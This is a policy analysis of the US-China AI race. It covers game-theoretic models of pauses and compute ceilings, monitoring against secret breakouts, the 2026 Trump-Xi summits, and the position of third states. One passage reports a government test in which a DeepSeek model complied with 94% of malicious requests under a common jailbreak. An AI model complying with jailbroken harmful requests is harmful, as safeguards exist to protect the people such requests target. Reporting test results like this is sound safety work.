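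Uncertainty can also frighten a state that is ahead. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, which started a space race by publicly showing that the two countries were closely matched. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons did not prompt its rivals to build any.

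These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they do not test it. The missile case is also mainly about building more weapons, whereas the model is about neglecting safety. Decisiveness is still a useful concept for AI. If extra compute reliably produces better models, small advantages matter a lot, and two well-informed rivals still racing with equal compute would have strong reasons to cut corners on safety.

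### The fear of a rival's monopoly

An agreement with equal ceilings is supposed to stop the race, and a trailing state has more reason to join if it doesn't expect to end up at the leader's mercy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the mere possibility of one state gaining world dominance through superintelligence could set off a security dilemma. That prospect would be less frightening under parity than when one state has a large lead. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* similarly presents Plan A as a way for both countries to take the time they need without worrying that the other will race ahead.

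A trailing state may also gamble to avoid losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a model by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a wider gap increases the risk of disaster when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. For bitter rivals, the Stafford model gives the opposite result to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the follower is certain to lose and so gains nothing by gambling. A follower with some chance of winning by luck might well gamble.

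Whether parity can end the race depends on what each government would do if it knew that the other had stopped. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by advancing, whatever the other does. The paper disputes this, arguing partly that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), rivals who face a high risk of disaster prefer to stop as long as the others stop too. But if they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will give way.

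Whether states race depends as much on the size of the winner's prize as on the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that weigh the prize against the risk when choosing between a race and a moratorium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the winner gains enough, states will race however terrible the shared catastrophe would be. An equal ceiling might help by making a decisive win harder, but only if a state cannot win decisively by cheating.

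### How long a leader can pause alone

If the United States stopped improving its AI, China would probably take longer to catch up than its present lag suggests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to close it. Much of China's progress comes from copying the United States, which would no longer be producing anything new to copy.

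Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model around this idea. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides the follower's progress into its own research, *a*, and diffusion, which is what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a share *δ* of the capability gap *G* each month, so the follower's speed is *a* + *δG*. If the leader halts and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after:

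*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

Suppose the follower is six units behind and has been advancing by one unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, supplying only 0.4 units a month when the gap has halved and almost nothing by the end. The follower therefore needs about 12 months to catch up, compared with six if it kept its original speed.

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures of a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time to calculate that diffusion must account for about 80% of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured that share directly, and both inputs are judgements.

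With these figures, the leader can pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Gan estimates the benefit using a scenario in which AI has just automated software engineering and would, at full speed, surpass human experts in every field 18 months later. These are the chances of catastrophe if the danger ends once either country reaches that point:

| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
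|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

The rival's cooperation adds little in the first year, but it helps by allowing a longer pause. The figures also depend heavily on assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If both had to go through the dangerous period, the chance of catastrophe would be 94% after a lone pause and 79% after a joint pause of 24 months.

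The leader could also slow down. If it spent at least 0.85% of its compute on improving its models, it would stay ahead until they surpassed human experts. If it spent only 0.5% on improving them and a quarter on safety, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. Protecting its methods would also gain the leader time, since halving their diffusion would extend the longest pause it could take alone to about 15 months.

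### What it takes to deter a secret advance

A pause of several years requires an agreement, and each side then has to decide whether to cheat. In Gan's model, a country values its survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, and it expects half of that control if both countries pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2. These assumptions produce four payoffs:

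| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would race. Gan admits that no evidence supports the choice of 1 and 4 as values, and the temptation to cheat is also sensitive to the other inputs. If a lone breakout carried a 34% risk of catastrophe instead of 20%, its payoff would fall to 2.5, the same as for cooperating, and neither country would have a reason to cheat. Two governments that both thought catastrophe likely enough would therefore need much less monitoring than Gan calculates.

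With Gan's payoffs, monitoring has to supply the deterrent. Each country pays for a system that detects a secret advance at an average rate of *m* findings a month. If it does so within the response window of *w* months, the other country restarts its own programme and the two race. The threat to restart is credible because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The chance that a cheat escapes detection throughout the window is *e*^(−*mw*), so cheating does not pay if:

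1.0 + 2.2 × *e*^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5

The 2.2 is the difference between a successful breakout and a race. Rearranging gives *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383, so a shorter window requires more frequent findings.

Cooperation gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than a race does, but monitoring at a rate of *m* findings a month lowers that payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will therefore accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a minimum window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

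At the start the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so 0.0319 findings a month are enough to deter cheating. This deterrence is rather weak, because monitors would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, and cheating would be unprofitable only because a race is so much worse than cooperation. A government that wanted to limit a cheat's chance of success to 10% would need about 0.19 findings a month, three and a half times as many as either country would pay for. Even with enough monitoring, the two countries might still race if each expected the other to.

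The cost of 27 covers only resources, not what inspectors might learn about the other side's secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Including that would make the critical window longer than 6.89 months.

### Why the agreement weakens with time

During the pause, neither country improves its models, so the gap in capability stays the same. But Gan assumes that both keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more compute for its secret programme and needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level.

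| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, a race is worth more to each country than an agreement with enough monitoring to work, even though neither has cheated and the leader is as far ahead as on the first day.

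The date moves a lot when Gan changes the assumptions:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, so it would need several of the favourable changes at once.

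Gan's dates also depend on the risks the two governments perceive. At the scenario's 80% risk of catastrophe from a race, the leader would at first rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart would deter no one. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after about six months. At the standard monitoring cost, cooperation would then be worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a much lower catastrophe risk, an agreement would be worth so little that it would last almost no time. The exact date of 18.9 months therefore deserves little weight. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it holds whenever compute grows and capability does not.

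Being overtaken may not be as bad as the model assumes. Gan treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen level. But even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still be first to surpass human experts, in month 39.6, because the follower would have nobody to copy after taking the lead and its own research would be only about 13% as fast as the leader's. Gan's assumption is justified only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for a cyberattack.

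### A follower with more compute

The follower in the main example depends mostly on diffusion, which fades as the follower catches up. Gan also considers followers that do more of their own research. In the table, every follower starts six months behind, and the first column gives the share of the leader's compute that would produce as much research as the follower does itself.

| Follower's own research, in terms of the leader's compute | Progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
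|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| About 7% | 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| About 18% | 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 50% | None | 6.0 months | Never |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months | Never |

The main example may already underestimate China. If the United States has seven to nine times as much compute, China has about 11–14% of the American total, not the example's 1.7%. If Chinese researchers used their chips as productively as Americans do, China would fall between the second and third followers, and an agreement would last less than eight months. They may be less productive, but the example holds only if they are much less productive.

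A follower with the leader's compute would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. That monitoring would cost each country about 2.3, while cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so the agreement could start only if the cost fell by about a third. Even at half the cost, the agreement would last only about five months by Gan's formula if compute kept growing. The 4.4-month estimate also leaves out anything the follower learns from the leader, which would let it catch up sooner.

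Equal capability causes a further problem, because a country that cheats takes the lead as soon as it makes any progress, and no amount of monitoring could stop it in time. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive between equals, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the scenario. If six months were enough, the agreement would never be worthwhile. It would last 5.7 months if a decisive lead were nine months, and 12.4 months if it were a year. Two equal states can rely on such an agreement only if they think a small lead is not worth much.

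Parity does help in one respect, by making an agreement last longer. The countries in Gan's model expect equal control of the future, but a leader that keeps a large advantage would presumably expect more than half. If its share were 60%, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from a breakout, and the agreement would last only 2.9 months instead of 18.9. By the same formulas, a leader that expected more than about 62% could not get an agreement started at all. By going from 60% to 50%, the leader would give up 0.36 of its payoff from a joint pause, a fairly modest loss for another 16 months of agreement.

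Gan does not link the two effects, but they would probably occur together, because a state that gained compute would both catch up faster and expect a larger share of control.

### A cap slows the clock, but parity can shorten the window

Gan does not model a cap on compute, so only the table's figures for growing compute are Gan's. The figures for capped compute are inferred from Gan's equations by setting compute growth to zero and leaving everything else unchanged.

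| Compute during the pause | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Follower keeps its present share, and compute grows | 12.0 months | 5.7 months |
| Follower keeps its present stock, and growth stops | About 15 months | About 15 months |
| Follower has the leader's compute, and compute grows | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |
| Follower has the leader's compute, and growth stops | 5.1 months | 5.1 months |

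A cap that stops growth would keep the window from shrinking, because a secret programme that started in the third year would be no faster than one that started on the first day. But if the follower built up to the leader's level, the window would be only 5.1 months from the beginning, below the critical 6.89.

How the two countries reach parity therefore matters. If a leader with ten units of compute comes down to its rival's one, the rival's secret programme is no faster than before, and the window stays at about 15 months. If the rival is allowed to build up to ten, the window shrinks to about five months. The same calculation, with no diffusion, gives a window of about 7.2 months for a common ceiling at half the leader's present compute, which is just enough to make the agreement worthwhile. By this measure a low equal ceiling is safer than a high one, although hidden chips give a larger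 advantage under a low ceiling.

A leader that cuts its compute also gives up its chance to recover. In Gan's main example, the leader can fall behind during the pause and still finish first because its research is so much faster. With equal compute, it might never regain the lead. The assumption that a breakout is decisive once the leader is overtaken looks doubtful today, but it would be more realistic under parity. The leader would have a longer window, but missing it would have worse consequences.

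Capping only military compute would not keep the window from shrinking, because civilian companies would keep adding chips that either government could use for a secret advance. Better algorithms could also shorten the window about as quickly as the fourfold yearly growth in compute that Gan assumes. An agreement would therefore have to restrain research as well as chips, as Gan's pause does.

Gan may also be too pessimistic because the secret programme in the model uses the follower's whole normal research effort, which would be hard to conceal if inspectors were auditing its data centres. Suppose the follower could use only hidden chips equal to 1% of the leader's compute, and this stock did not grow. The follower would need about 51 months to catch up, by Gan's equations, if it learned nothing from the leader, but only about 17 if diffusion continued at the assumed rate. Both times are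 well above the critical window, so an agreement could survive a small hidden stock. But the open research that Plan A recommends would make the shorter time more likely.

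## Would the leading and trailing states accept such a limit?

Even an agreement that leaves each side enough time to answer a breakout may fail because one government refuses to sign it. President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at three summits in 2026. Published accounts describe a dialogue, an emergency channel and a principle about human control of military AI, but no limit on compute or talks about one.

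### Three summits

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first American president to do so in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced a few days later that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. The spokesperson mentioned promoting the technology and improving its governance, but not weapons. Researchers at Fudan University noted that trade negotiators were now coordinating AI issues for both governments, and expected the talks to focus on export controls and the governance of models. Trade officials are a practical choice because they meet often, but they could hardly negotiate inspections of military data centres by themselves.

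Before Xi and Trump met at the White House on September 24, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed restrictions. Afterwards, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for dealing with serious incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. The dialogue's name uses "super intelligence" because it is Trump's preferred term for all AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs.

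According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that AI must stay under human control (*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September measures are not arms control, because they include no verification and would not restrain either side's development of AI or change the balance between them. Lonergan prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that might keep an accident from escalating.

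The presidents dealt most directly with military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on television the next day, in remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also, more narrowly, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Under the narrower version, an army could still let software run a small drone attack by itself. "Involved" could also mean anything from approving each target to switching the system on. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

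China's published account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. In 2024 the two countries agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, they have now extended that principle to conventional operations.

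Human control would not limit compute, because a state could put an officer in charge of every attack and still use a million AI agents to plan them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened export controls to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Trump also opposed global AI regulation while in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

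Bessent insisted that the principle of human control had nothing to do with competition, and said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead. The administration will apparently accept a rule on how armed forces use AI if the rule doesn't weaken the US position relative to its rivals, but an equal ceiling on compute would weaken that position a great deal.

### The leader's case for refusing

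Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject limits of any kind. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that AI is a general capability, so governments cannot count and cap it as they do missiles. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no difference in the inventory. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, with their editing.)

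The argument works well against a limit on military use, which is hard to verify for this reason, but less well against a limit on chips, because inspectors at a few factories could count most new ones. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict export controls on hardware, rented computing and chips already in circulation. To enforce such controls, American officials would have to locate the chips without China's help. Treaty inspectors would need much the same information but would have some right to ask for it.

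Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while Communist Party officials would make sure Chinese companies did not. This difference is a good reason to demand inspection, but it does not show that inspection would fail. In one of their main precedents, Germany's rearmament after the First World War, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act.

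Their remaining argument is that China gains from delay because it trails in advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it would like to slow everyone else down while it speeds up. This depends on the claim about cheating, since a ceiling that held both sides to the same level would stop China from speeding up once it reached the ceiling. Dodge and Hochberg take China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as evidence that it wants AI arms control. But they describe the proposal as covering cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, and a government can want all of those without wanting a ceiling.

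Anthropic's *2028* (2026) defends the lead on different grounds, based on what each government would do with advanced AI. It compares two futures. In one, the United States tightens its export controls, curbs distillation and has models 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese laboratories stay within a few months of American ones. China then adopts AI faster than democracies do, and the balance of power shifts in its favour. Anthropic fears that advanced AI would let an authoritarian government automate surveillance and repression that used to require many willing people. It also expects armed forces to field new AI capabilities within weeks.

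Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper testing. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since it finds a tie the most dangerous position. Anthropic also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. That result matters for public release but has little bearing on a military ceiling, since armed forces can remove the safeguards from models they run themselves.

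Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and has a commercial interest in keeping chips from them, though that does not make its argument wrong. A bigger problem is that neither of the futures it compares includes a verified limit on both countries. The comparison gives the United States good reasons to prefer a large lead to a small one, but it does not show whether a large lead is better than an agreement. Keeping the lead in military compute would also do little about repression inside China, where the police could run surveillance on civilian chips.

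### Export controls as leverage

A leader could also refuse a limit now to get a better one later. Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give the United States "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, and thinks talks on safety are most likely to succeed while the American advantage is large. It does not say what Washington should ask for or offer in return.

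The most obvious thing the United States could offer China is chips. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints, and that an executive at a Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". If the Chinese government valued the chips as highly, it might accept a good deal of inspection in return for them.

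Bessent said that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. A government that passes up chips it can already buy is unlikely to open its data centres for the chance to buy more of them, though it might do so for better ones. But Chinese commentators expect further American restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026), and the more self-sufficient those companies become, the less reason China would have to accept such an offer.

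Easing export controls on chips in return for China's agreement would also work against a low ceiling. The chips would help China build up towards the American level, which would shorten the response window. Washington could reimpose the controls if China broke the agreement, but it could not recover the chips already delivered.

An example with invented figures shows when waiting for more leverage makes sense. Suppose China would accept a ratio of 3 to 1 in America's favour today, which would give the United States 75% of the two countries' combined military compute. If the United States waits, it can get 4 to 1 (80%) if its export controls work, but only parity (50%) if they fail. Waiting therefore raises its expected share only if the controls have more than an 83% chance of working. The threshold is high because a state that is already far ahead gains little share from a better ratio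 and can lose much more if its lead disappears.

If China would accept only parity today, waiting looks better, because the United States can still get parity later, although danger builds up in the meantime. Supporters of the leverage argument therefore need some idea of what China would accept now, which the United States can learn only by asking.

### The leader's case for accepting

The AI Futures Project makes the fullest case for trading away a lead, although its proposal, Plan A, covers much more than a military ceiling. A leading state might accept a limit because its lead will not last, because the lead does not protect it from the worst dangers, or because it can get better terms while it is still ahead.

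The argument that the lead is fading is stronger for models, where the lead is only months, than for chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. If a 10-to-1 lead in compute shrank at that rate, it would still be between 2.5 to 1 and 5 to 1 after a decade. The gap may even widen in the short run. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A president who expects the decisive advances in AI within five years could reasonably plan on keeping the lead in compute until then.

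The dangers that a lead cannot remove are a stronger reason to sign. MIRI fears that nobody could control a superintelligence, whoever built it, and Rendall and colleagues think the prospect of one state's dominance could provoke a rival. American companies would also keep racing each other even if China were years behind, so a national lead only partly relieves the pressure to cut corners that worries Anthropic. But most of these dangers come from civilian laboratories, so they are better reasons for a broad agreement like Plan A than for a limit on the compute that armed forces own.

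Plan A also illustrates the terms a leader might get. Its open research would let China catch up, but the United States would hold most of the chips that both sides keep in protected storage. The trailing state might accept that imbalance while it was well behind, but it would have little reason to do so after catching up.

None of this has much appeal for a government that sees AI as a contest with one winner. Lonergan quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". A leading state with that view would value its share of compute very highly and would agree to a limit only if it thought the danger of racing outweighed that value.

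### Would China accept an equal ceiling?

Plan A argues that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing. An equal ceiling would remove a lead that China has little prospect of closing soon. A treaty with the same limit for both countries would also give China formal equality. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the September talks in terms of equality and mutual respect, and its spokesperson in May called the two countries the "two leading AI powers". The treaty would also meet China's demand in nuclear arms control that the states with the largest arsenals cut first.

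China also has security reasons to accept a limit. Lonergan cites an official Chinese position paper from 2021 warning that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation, escalate conflicts and damage strategic stability. A weaker state has more reason to worry about these risks because it is less able to absorb the damage if a crisis goes wrong.

Beijing may not think it is losing, though. Asia Times reports that many commentators in Chinese state media think Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to AI partnerships that China formed with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. China's latest five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

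Statements in state media are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. Anthropic suspects that officials who call export controls futile are trying to influence American policy, and contrasts them with Chinese executives who complain about the chip shortage. But even if the public confidence is insincere, a government that has told its citizens they are winning would find it awkward to sign an agreement mainly to avoid losing. Chinese leaders may also care most about how widely factories and foreign customers use Chinese AI, in which case a gap in chips would seem less serious to them than to an American analyst.

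The two governments would probably also disagree about how high to set the ceiling. China's main complaint about American AI policy is that export controls hold its companies back, so it wants more chips for itself at least as much as it wants fewer for the United States. A high ceiling and an end to the controls would give it room to grow. The United States would be safer with a low ceiling, which would keep any secret Chinese programme small and slow. An agreement could therefore fail even if both governments liked the idea of parity.

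Inspection may be the hardest condition for Beijing to accept. Lonergan notes that Chinese leaders see AI partly as a matter of the party's security. Monitors who could tell what a data centre was running might learn how the party watches its citizens and its own officials. Inspections were dangerous for Saddam Hussein because they could reveal the same kind of information. China might therefore refuse monitors even if it had no hidden chips.

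Dodge and Hochberg worry that China would sign and then cheat, but a strict enough inspection system might keep a China that planned to cheat from signing at all. The United States would then lose some time in negotiation but keep its lead. The more dangerous outcome is a compromise in which China accepts partial inspection and American negotiators, keen to finish, persuade themselves that it is enough.

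The AI Futures Project gives Plan A a 5–20% chance of beginning. If that depended only on the consent of the two governments, and they were equally likely to agree and decided independently, each would have a 22–45% chance of agreeing. So one can be rather pessimistic about the agreement without thinking that either government is certain to refuse. Once the plan began, both governments would have to keep to it for more than a decade, through several American elections, and the estimate does not cover whether they would.

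These figures do not directly apply to a ceiling on military compute. Such a ceiling would not restrict AI companies, which should make it easier to pass in both countries. But the leader would have to accept parity in the area where governments care most about relative standing.

### States outside the agreement

A cap on two powers also changes their position relative to other states. Suppose a hypothetical third state holds 0.2 units of military compute when the United States has ten and China has one.

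| Arrangement | United States compared with third state | China compared with third state |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 3, after China builds up to it | 15 to 1 | 15 to 1 |

The third state gains on the United States under either ceiling. If its stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace of global chip sales, it would reach a one-unit ceiling in about 21 months and could then overtake both signatories. The United States would have given up nine units to limit one rival while leaving another unrestricted. A two-power cap therefore needs some provision for third states, even if none is a serious competitor today.

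**Russia** would gain on the United States without signing anything. Its nuclear arsenal already gives it a place in great-power talks, including the Shenzhen meeting, the first between the American, Chinese and Russian presidents, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Its weak AI industry would give it much less claim to join talks on compute. But Russia could undermine an agreement by hosting chips for China. Chinese companies already rent many chips abroad, and a cap that counted only chips on each country's own soil would miss them.

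**India** has a disputed border with China, so it would presumably care more about Chinese compute than American compute. A low ceiling would stop China's military stock from growing and give India time to narrow the gap. A high ceiling would let China's lead over India grow from 5:1 to 15:1 in the example, and would remove the American lead that helps to balance China. India might well support a low ceiling and oppose a high one.

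**American allies** would complicate the count. Suppose they hold 0.8 units between them, and China has no allies with significant compute. If the United States and China were each capped at one unit, the American side would still lead by 1.8 to 1. That lead would make the cap easier for Washington to accept, but it would probably also prompt China to demand that allied compute count towards the American total. If allied compute were counted and the allies kept what they had, the United States could keep only 0.2 units.

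Allies that rely on American protection might also lose confidence in it. Anthropic argues that a commanding lead deters aggression and makes the United States a more attractive partner. If Japan or South Korea doubted that protection, it might build up its own military AI, and the treaty would then reduce total military compute by less than intended.

The limit would depend on the cooperation of some allies, because inspectors would need access to TSMC's factories in Taiwan and to the sales records of the Dutch lithography company. Taiwan would have particular reason to worry about a ceiling on all compute. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* points out that Trump cannot reduce American support for the island without endangering American AI ambitions, which rely on its chips. A ceiling on all compute would lower American demand for those chips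 and weaken that reason to support Taiwan. Taiwan would have less to fear on this count from a ceiling on military compute alone, which would hardly affect demand.

The two powers could try to limit third states' military compute by controlling chip sales to them. But the countries that partnered with China in July would resent a limit they had no part in negotiating, and Beijing would be reluctant to enforce it against them. Washington might prefer a clause that raised both ceilings if any third state reached, say, half the limit. That would protect its standing against newcomers, though every increase would bring back some of the military compute the agreement was meant to remove.
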